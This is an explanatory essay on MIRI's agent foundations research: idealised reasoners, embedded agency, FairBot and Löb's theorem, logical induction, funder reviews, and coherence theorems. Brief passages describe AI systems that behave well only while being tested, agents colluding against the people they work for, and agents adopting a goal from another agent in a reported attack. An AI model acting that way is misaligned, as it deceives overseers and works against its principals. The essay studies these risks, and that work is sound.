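Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended the study of ideal cases in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018. Its characters have aeroplanes and cannons but not calculus or Newton's laws. Beth and her colleagues at an institute worry that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Alfonso thinks the pilot can point the nose at the Moon and steer. The institute is studying how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it alarms her that she can't solve it.

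The problem takes a few lines with Newton's laws. A ball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres in the first second. The Earth's surface curves 4.9 metres below a straight line over about 7,900 metres. A ball travelling at 7,900 metres per second therefore falls as fast as the ground curves away, so it never lands. A real launch violates all of these assumptions, but satellites in low orbits move at nearly this speed.

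Beth says her work is an attempt to get the chance of success above roughly zero, not to raise it from 99% to 100%. She doesn't claim that a proof would guarantee a landing, and she would give even a plan that looks thoroughly solid in ideal conditions about 85% confidence at best.

The dialogue clearly explains what MIRI was trying to do, but it isn't evidence that MIRI had picked the right problems. Readers can see that the cannonball problem is worth solving because they already know Newton's theory, but Beth doesn't know it and admits that it is hard to tell in advance which questions are important. Newton also had measurements of the planets and of falling bodies. Many other laws of gravity are mathematically just as good, and only observation could show which one is correct. Some defenders of agent foundations reply that they are looking for something more like calculus, which describes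 change in general and could not have been found by collecting data about cooling coffee. If they are right, the lack of data matters less, but it is not yet clear that agency has such a general theory.

Real rocketry needed repeated attempts as well as theory. In January 1959, the Soviet Union aimed the Luna 1 probe at the Moon and missed by about 6,000 kilometres because an engine burn was mistimed. Luna 2 hit the Moon that September.

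Whether ideal cases are informative may also depend on whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on practically everything about the organism and its environment. Sceptics of agent foundations call the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold this view find it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, or that a given body of evidence always supports one correct degree of confidence. The sceptics point out that human and animal minds are messy, as are neural networks, the closest imitation so far.

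Some defenders of MIRI's research replied that it had never depended on this view. They thought that rationality was probably more like fitness, and that biologists are very glad to have a theory of fitness. Without the theory of evolution, a biologist could describe any number of animals and still not know why they have so much in common. The defenders wanted an equivalent theory for agents, even if its concepts turned out to be untidy.

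The sceptics then narrowed and improved their objection. Fitness is a useful concept, but "perfect fitness" probably isn't. They doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by thinking about organisms that live forever or have infinitely many offspring. Similarly, one machine can be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as a perfectly rational machine for both to approximate. The sceptics thought that MIRI was mostly studying perfect rationality, and that a theory of intelligence was more likely to come from studying how existing minds work.

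The defenders partly agreed. They said they had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent assigns a probability to everything and maximises expected utility. Much of their work, they said, was an attempt to make this idea more realistic. Their main example was logical induction, a MIRI result about reasoners that have not had time to work out everything their beliefs imply. The sceptics doubted that repairing an incoherent ideal would achieve much. The defenders replied that the ideal already helps people, for example when they choose between gambles.

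The value of an idealized result depends partly on whether real cases get closer to it as conditions approach the ideal. As the air gets thinner, a real cannonball's path gets steadily closer to the one calculated for a vacuum. But some limits are misleading. Suppose two players repeat a game in which each gains by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. If they both know which round is the last, and each knows that the other reasons perfectly, they will cheat in that round. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round, whether there are ten rounds or a million. If the game never ends, and the players care enough about the future, they can deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate. The result for the infinite game is therefore wrong for every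 finite game, however long. A theorem about an infinitely intelligent agent could be wrong about every real one in the same way.

People may also never build anything that resembles an ideal agent. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant thought that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that this would be very unlike a system built for safety from the start. If he was right, a theory of ideal agents may be more useful for designing a different kind of system than for predicting what the kluge will do, in which case the theory helps only if somebody is willing to build that system.

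### Exact concepts before the machines

Luke Muehlhauser used causality as his model case for making concepts exact. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), he describes how philosophers argued for centuries about whether and how we can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that we can sometimes infer causes from observations without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds.

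Suppose that rain and a sprinkler with a random timer both make a lawn wet. Over all days, the rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it almost certainly rained. If the wet lawn had instead caused both the rain and the sprinkling, the two would tend to occur together over all days, but would be unrelated once we knew whether the lawn was wet. Observations can therefore rule out some explanations without anybody touching the sprinkler, provided that no coincidence hides a real connection.

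Muehlhauser hoped that researchers could do the same for what MIRI then called Friendly AI, meaning a powerful AI that reliably benefits people. He said they had turned toy versions of two problems about self-modifying machines into mathematics, but only to understand the problems better. He admitted that people seem much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into engineering. His example was Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. It doesn't solve the whole problem of learning from experience, though some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed that it did. No computer can run the full method, so people must have found the gap by argument. This is mildly encouraging for a field without experiments, though less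 so given that such good thinkers had missed the gap.

Soares argued from the history of chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a supposed chess-playing machine had to be a hoax, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, and chess moves do not. The machine was a hoax, but Poe's argument was wrong. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess. It would trace every possible continuation to the end of the game, score a win for White as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and then work backwards. On White's turn, a position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it, and on Black's turn, the lowest. No real computer can examine that many continuations, but someone who understands the method knows what a practical program has to approximate. Deep Blue beat the world champion nearly half a century later.

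MIRI therefore looked for problems that people would not know how to solve even in a much easier form. It kept those that researchers could study mathematically, that ordinary AI research would probably not address, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine. One example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get high scores from an indestructible box, the computer could learn to do so by brute force. It would consider every program that might be producing the scores, discard those that did not fit its observations, and take the actions that the remaining programs predicted would score best. It would not need to understand how those programs worked. To maximize diamond, however, the computer would have to identify carbon atoms within its own model of the world, and still be able to do so after discovering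 that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. According to MIRI, nobody in 2015 knew how to write a program that could do this, even in principle.

This example also shows what is wrong with the comparison to chess. Shannon had exact rules, a board with nothing hidden and an agreed definition of winning. A chess program cannot win by altering the board or redefining checkmate, so chess is in effect an indestructible box. Alignment has no complete list of legal moves, no clear boundary between the player and the game, and no agreed definition of winning. Alignment researchers therefore have to formalise their problem before they can show how to solve it, as Shannon did for chess, and Muehlhauser thought people formalise problems badly.

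Kolmogorov and Alan Turing are better precedents, because they replaced informal concepts with exact ones. But Kolmogorov could draw on centuries of calculations about games of chance, and Turing knew how people compute by following rules. Altair thinks agent foundations researchers have just as much experience of agents. One commenter on his post objected that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, and that people remember the successes of pure thought and forget the failures. Another replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thinking on paper has produced some of science's most valuable concepts, including information theory. Neither tried to count the successes and failures, which would be difficult because failed theories leave fewer traces.

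In the rocket dialogue, Beth wants exactness early for much the same reason as Suppes. As long as a rocket design is only a vague flowchart, its inventor can answer every objection by saying that his rocket won't do that.

Critics have almost the opposite worry, that someone who finds a neat mathematical model may start to see confirmation of it everywhere and not stop to ask whether the approach makes sense from first principles. Defenders answer that physicists and economists often use mathematics to sketch a problem, much as other people use words, and that a sketch doesn't have to be right in every detail. Both sides may be correct, because exactness exposes only some mistakes. Any competent reader can check what follows from a model's assumptions, but it is much harder to check whether the model resembles anything people will build. A researcher who likes the model will probably judge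 that resemblance too generously.

*Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* (2025), by a researcher at the AI safety group PIBBSS, describes a similar danger as an "elegance trap". Theorists whose early results were useful often keep extending their programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas, and convince themselves that the extensions have applications. The post also calls some other funded projects scientific word salad. But it says that a real understanding of AI will require more theory, and that people who have learned to fear ungrounded research sometimes dismiss even modest, obviously useful ideas as too theoretical. Outsiders have trouble telling useful theory from ungrounded theory, because judging even one programme takes a lot of reading. Open Philanthropy used twelve anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI's papers (Soares, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized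 Reviews*, 2016).

### Does an early start follow?

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises don't show that formal work will be ready in time or that it is the best use of researchers' time. They also don't support the stronger view that the mathematics has to come first. *Why Agent Foundations?* describes people who expect no substantive progress on alignment until someone answers questions such as how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. Yet some useful theory has followed experiments. Irving says that researchers at OpenAI first encountered obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, by watching people debate physics problems. He says the theoretical model was then easy to write. UK AISI has a more modest programme for learning theory, which studies when and why training methods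 succeed or fail. It hopes to find indicators that predict failure, proofs that some approaches cannot work, and new algorithms, none of which requires a definition of agency first.

Time is the most obvious difficulty. Even Yudkowsky, formerly the best-known advocate of agent foundations, now thinks too little time remains for it to have much effect. Its remaining defenders answer that nobody knows how much time is left, and that governments might extend it. They also expect that policy and experimental methods together could control roughly human-level systems for a while but not much more capable ones, so somebody will eventually need the theory. The work takes few resources, and people who are good at this kind of mathematics might not be good at training neural networks.

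Those are reasonable arguments for funding some theory, though they depend on having years to spare. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, but he still wants more theory, partly because he expects AI to do much of it. Computers can check proofs, so developers can train models to prove theorems without people judging each attempt, which could make theory much faster. AI will probably help less with choosing the definitions, because checking a proof doesn't show whether a theorem about "agents" applies to any real machine.

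Defenders also say that mathematical safety work is unlikely to speed up the development of dangerous AI. This is probably true of most of it, but safety work is not always clearly separate from work that makes AI more capable. At least one person who thinks about agent foundations has avoided publishing several ideas for over a year because they seemed relevant to building more capable systems. According to MIRI, Google DeepMind's founders cited four signs that it was time to work on general AI, and one was Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, which described how to solve any reinforcement learning problem in principle.

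## What research on idealised reasoners produced

MIRI's agent foundations research tried to do without two assumptions of standard decision theory that are false of every real machine: that an agent is separate from the world it acts on, and that it already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Researchers found a program that cooperates with unfamiliar programs by proving theorems about them, and a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet.

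### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only by pressing buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. Nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold an accurate model of all of it. She is made of the same materials as everything else, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her.

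Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI predicts its observations and rewards using Solomonoff induction, which gives a program of length *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, so none of the worlds it considers contains anything like AIXI.

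Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing for Emmy into four overlapping problems:

- Decision theory. Alexei can compare what would happen if he pressed each button. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world, and if she knows herself well enough to predict it, it is unclear what "the result of doing otherwise" means.
- Embedded world-models. All of Emmy's models leave something out, whereas many guarantees about learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true.
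- Robust delegation. Emmy may build a successor more intelligent than she is, and she needs it to pursue what she wanted.
- Subsystem alignment. Emmy's parts may have goals of their own. If she searches for a good problem-solver, she may find one that behaves well only while she is testing it.

The last problem comes with an argument about the limits of testing. Suppose a program should print only 1s, a single 0 is a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. Among programs of a given length, the longest such delay grows faster with the length than any computable function, so nobody can calculate a number of tests that would always be enough. The argument is correct about the worst case but has little relevance to products, because someone who needs a program for a year doesn't care about a 0 it would print billions of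 years from now. A program that can recognise when testing has ended is more worrying, and its delay could be quite short.

### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Emmy's world may also contain other agents that can predict her. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single round of the cheating game described earlier. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect (cheat). They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a point more whatever the other player does, so players who know nothing about each other's reasoning will both defect. In the 1980s, game theorists began to ask what would happen if the players were programs that could read each other's code before choosing.

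The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but cooperation ends if somebody adds a comment to one copy, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. These axioms can express facts about programs because numbers can encode programs and proofs. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate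 with it. When two FairBots play each other, each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "*P* has a proof in Peano arithmetic", and read the arrow as "if … then". The theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

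Löb's theorem implies that arithmetic can prove □*P* → *P* only for sentences *P* that it can prove anyway, even though □*P* → *P* means only that *P* is true if it has a proof. For example, let *P* be "0 = 1". Then □*P* → *P* means that arithmetic does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that it is consistent. Arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

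The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence *S*, "if *S* has a proof, then *P*", which can be constructed by Gödel's methods. Assume that arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*.

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* has one.
2. *P* follows from *S* together with "*S* has a proof". So if *S* has a proof, *P* has one too.
3. By assumption, if *P* has a proof, then *P*. So if *S* has a proof, then *P*.
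4. This is exactly what *S* says, so we have just proved *S*.
5. *S* therefore has a proof, and *P* follows by step 3. Arithmetic can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves *P*.

Take two FairBots, perhaps written by different people in different programming languages. Let *A* be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* be the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

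1. The first program cooperates if *B* has a proof, so □*B* → *A*. For the same reason, □*A* → *B*.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" can easily get a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
3. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, both programs will find the proofs they need, and both will cooperate. In symbols, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".
5. Each program eventually finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates.

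Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the argument above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects", even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 points when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. For the second proof it needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An inconsistent arithmetic would prove every statement,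 including the false one that the always-defecting program cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with that program.

Löb's theorem can also make an agent behave foolishly. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Such a proof exists, although it seems that none should. Let *P* be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If *P* has a proof, an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. The first half of *P* is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So □*P* → *P*, and by Löb's theorem *P* has a proof. The agent therefore takes the $5,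 and Demski and Garrabrant point out that more thinking won't correct the mistake.

Shoppers don't have this problem, but the example shows that one obvious way to formalise "what would happen if I did otherwise" is wrong, which might have been hard to notice without the mathematics.

### Prices for unproved statements

An agent often has to act before it has found a proof, and it then needs something like a probability. Ordinary probability theory requires *B* to be at least as probable as *A* whenever *A* implies *B*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would do better to assign a 10% probability to its being a 7.

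*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the reasoner sets new prices and has to buy or sell at those prices with programs called traders, while a slow theorem-prover outputs more theorems. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

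A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. This definition uses a weaker version of an old argument for probability theory, which says that your probabilities are irrational if you would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose you money.

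Many sensible habits of reasoning follow from this one condition. If a sentence and its negation both kept selling for 40 cents, a trader could buy one share in each for 80 cents in total and be sure of getting $1 back, without knowing what the sentence meant. If a price kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle.

The digits of π are a better example, because traders cannot be certain about any single bet. Suppose each day brings a new claim that some digit is a 7, and the digit is always too far along for any efficient trader to calculate in time. If a tenth of these digits are 7s and the price stays at 15 cents, a trader can sell shares at an average profit of 5 cents each, because it pays out an average of 10 cents per share. It can limit its risk by waiting for the theorem-prover to settle old bets before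 making new ones. If the price stays at 5 cents, the trader can buy instead. To prevent any efficient trader from making an unlimited profit, the price must approach 10 cents. This assumes that the digits have no pattern an efficient trader could use, which is plausible but unproven.

Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that satisfies the condition. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one fund and limits how much each of them can lose. It then sets prices at which the fund can make almost nothing that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. This amount shrinks fast enough from day to day that the fund's total profit stays limited. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the fund would exploit it too, because it includes a small share of that trader's bets. The limit on the fund's profit therefore means that no efficient trader can exploit the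 market.

A logical inductor's prices exist only because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and switch abruptly to selling at 50, no price would be stable. With gradual orders, the price settles very close to 50 cents. A logical inductor can therefore have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

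Logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", according to the paper, and the algorithm is extremely slow. The result is also an especially weak kind of asymptotic guarantee, because there can be no computable bound on how long a logical inductor will take to form good beliefs. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every theorem and every price below $1, a day after which the theorem would always cost more than that price. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the sentence's price was too low for a theorem under the rule. One of these searches would always succeed, because every theorem has a proof and a non-theorem's price never approaches $1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem, so no such rule can exist.

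A logical inductor also can't choose which questions to prioritise. It doesn't solve the problem of the two banknotes either, because Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how to reason sensibly about what would follow if a false statement were true.

Their defence is that Solomonoff induction has been useful even though no computer can run it. Statisticians and engineers often combine the predictions of many simple models, giving more weight to accurate models and less to complex ones, much as Solomonoff's method does. Logical induction might inspire similar methods for reasoning about mathematics and programs. This is possible, but the similarity between an ideal method and a practical one doesn't show that engineers needed the first to find the second.

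### What reviewers and funders made of it

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Its technical advisers and eight outside academics mostly thought the work was nontrivial but unimpressive. Together, the results seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning (training large neural networks) led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the most capable systems use deep learning, so that condition now looks likely to be met.

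The review was an incomplete test of the programme. It left out older work such as FairBot, partly because Paul Christiano had co-authored some of it and was one of the advisers. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI had not yet written it up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reviewed it. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for. This may have been true, but it makes the programme very hard for an outsider to assess.

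Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far. Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving it were largely unrelated to the theorems. It was uncertain about its own verdict, wanted more variety in AI safety research, and credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem when very few others were paying attention to it.

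A year later, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute much more, $3.75 million over three years. The grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, attributes the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. One enthusiastic review is not much evidence, but the first verdict on logical induction had also come from very few people. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then made several other grants in the field. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance. In February 2019, it added $2,652,500 over two years.

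In 2017 the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work published a fuller account of his doubts. He agreed that theories such as AIXI are unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he could find no example of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix what a real system did. He also noticed that AI researchers had taken up some of MIRI's other problems, such as how to build a machine that allows people to correct it, so MIRI's position outside academia was probably not the main reason so few of them took up this one. He thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He put the chance that this kind of theory would significantly help build aligned AI at about 20%, or about 10% after allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary, which would be quite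 good for cheap research on an important problem.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that people will build powerful agents while using the wrong basic concepts to think about them. They think critics often look for a more direct link between the research and AI risk. They do not expect anyone to write an advanced AI in formal logic, or a machine to cause a disaster because it is bad at one of their four problems. They compare their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. The position is coherent, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because it is always possible that one more concept would make the programme useful. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described this research as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

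MIRI's priorities changed several times. In 2017 it started new projects that relied much more on programming. MIRI's *2018 Update* described the aim as "deconfusion", which roughly means learning to think clearly about a confusing subject, and explained why MIRI would now keep new results private by default. Outsiders, who had struggled to judge the published work, could not judge the private work at all. In December 2020 MIRI called the newer projects largely a failure because its leaders no longer had enough hope in them. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, since it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. These decisions show that the programme's strongest supporters no longer expected the theorems to be enough, though this doesn't refute any theorem.

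### Later work and the gap to deployed systems

There seems to be no public evidence that FairBot or logical induction has changed how anyone builds a deployed AI system. In FairBot's case, the reason is that a language model's "source code" is mostly billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about its behaviour from them. FairBot would almost certainly fail to find a proof that such a model would cooperate, and would therefore defect. Even if two language models could read each other's numbers, they would not be transparent to each other in the sense the theorem requires.

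Mathematicians have nevertheless continued the work. Andrew Critch addressed the assumption of unlimited proof searches in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His version of FairBot considers only proofs up to length *k*, so it always gives an answer, and two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. The appendix of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the original FairBot proof for researchers who study groups of learning agents.

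The fullest recent account is *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that the mathematician Lionel Levine wrote in September 2026 to recruit other mathematicians. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of cooperation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Their system also writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs automatically. Checking the proofs by computer removes nearly all doubt about whether they are correct, but not about whether they apply to AI systems.

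Levine thinks games between programs are a natural model for AI agents that do business with one another. People judge whether others will keep their word by relying on contracts, audits and tone of voice, and programs could be more open with each other than people are. He also warns that agents might use this openness to collude against the people they work for. Agents can already work together harmfully without proofs. Levine recounts that in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another agent had given them.

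A rival approach is closer to what existing software could do. The program simulates its opponent and responds to the result, but with a small probability it acts without simulating. If that probability is 5%, a chain of programs simulating one another ends after 20 steps on average. Supporters consider this approach more robust and easier to understand than searching for proofs. Levine suggests that an agent could also use logical induction to estimate how likely another program is to cooperate before there is a proof either way. So far this is only a theoretical suggestion.

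His first open problem is how much longer the proof of *P* has to be than the proof of □*P* → *P*. An answer with definite numbers would show how large *k* must be before two limited FairBots cooperate. The result might apply to programs that people could run if the required length grew only moderately with the size of the programs, but if it grew very rapidly, the theorem would be of interest only for ideal agents. Levine suggests starting with a very simple proof system and recording the smallest *k* at which two particular programs cooperate, an unusually experimental approach for this field.

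His second problem concerns Emmy's models of the world and doesn't require reading an agent's code. It builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep choosing well when somebody changes how their environment works. If we know what such an agent is trying to achieve, we can work out from its choices what it believes causes what.

For example, suppose a patient has one of two conditions. Drug X cures 90% of patients with the first and none with the second, while drug Y cures 60% of patients with the second and none with the first. An experimenter sets the probability α of the first condition and tells it to the agent. As α rises, the agent should switch from Y to X at α = 0.4, where 0.9α = 0.6(1 − α). Someone who knew only that the agent wants to cure patients and that each drug works for just one condition could infer from the switch at 0.4 that the agent believes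 X is 1.5 times as effective as Y.

The theorem assumes that the experimenter can learn the agent's policy exactly, and Levine asks how many experiments would be enough if the experimenter could observe only individual choices. This question applies more closely to real systems, because people can already observe a deployed model's choices. But the method requires the experimenter to know the agent's goal in advance, because without further assumptions the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs.

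## What the coherence theorems imply about AI systems

Much early writing on AI safety assumed that future AI systems would maximise expected utility, and justified this assumption with coherence theorems. According to these theorems, an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. People disagree about whether capable AI systems must obey the axioms, and about how much we would learn if they did.

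### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best-known of these theorems comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 30% chance of a car and a 70% chance of a holiday. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
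- Transitivity. If the agent likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Continuity. Suppose the agent prefers the car to the holiday and the holiday to nothing. If the chance of the car is high enough, it prefers gambling between the car and nothing to taking the holiday. If the chance is low enough, it prefers the holiday.
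- Independence. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change its preference.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

To find the numbers, we assign a utility of 1 to the car and 0 to getting nothing. The agent is indifferent between the holiday and a gamble with some chance of the car, say 60%, and otherwise nothing, so the holiday has a utility of 0.6. By independence, we can replace the holiday with that gamble inside any larger lottery, and the agent will like the lottery just as much. A 50% chance of the holiday is therefore as good as a 30% chance of the car. We can reduce every lottery to some chance of the car in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with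 the bigger chance.

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) checked the theorem by computer using the proof language Lean 4, so the mathematics is not in serious doubt, but the axioms are more doubtful. Li describes completeness as an idealisation, because people sometimes find options hard to compare, and independence as often the most controversial axiom. The economist Maurice Allais found a famous counterexample to independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, which under independence should not change their preference.

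### Money pumps and the argument about AI

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that something bad happens to an agent that violates the axioms, which the theorem itself doesn't prove. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap something for a thing it prefers. It starts with A, then pays £1 to swap A for C, £1 to swap C for B, and £1 to swap B for A. It ends up with A and £3 poorer, and it would accept the same offers again.

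People can have such preferences for understandable reasons. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with an academic choosing between job contracts in 1955. In the standard version of the example, he prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in rank. The dean has heard about these preferences and charges him $20 to change contracts.

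The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this reasoning into AI safety. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), which presents his talk on the subject, says that any agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited, losing resources without getting anything it values in return. Yudkowsky later made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

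The argument usually goes like this:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, we can represent such systems as expected utility maximisers.

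Many writers then concluded that these systems would pursue goals in the ordinary sense and therefore seek power. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that many arguments about power-seeking still assume that AI systems have goals and optimise them, often in roughly this way.

There are at least two reasons to believe the second step. Levine suggests that competition may favour agents that behave like maximisers, even if nobody designed them to, because an agent that pays to trade in circles ends up poorer. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main way of training AI agents, uses an explicit objective, although the trained agent often doesn't adopt it.

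### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley, objected that the conclusion of this argument is almost empty. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point when the agent does what it would do given everything that has happened so far, and 0 points otherwise. The agent always gets the highest possible score, so even a robot that only twitches counts as an expected utility maximiser. Nobody can exploit the robot, but it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

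Even the victim of the money pump can be described as a maximiser. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that an agent's utilities might depend on when it has each item. The trader might want to have C rather than A at noon, B rather than C at one o'clock, and A rather than B at two o'clock. It would then have paid £3 in total for three swaps that each gave it what it wanted.

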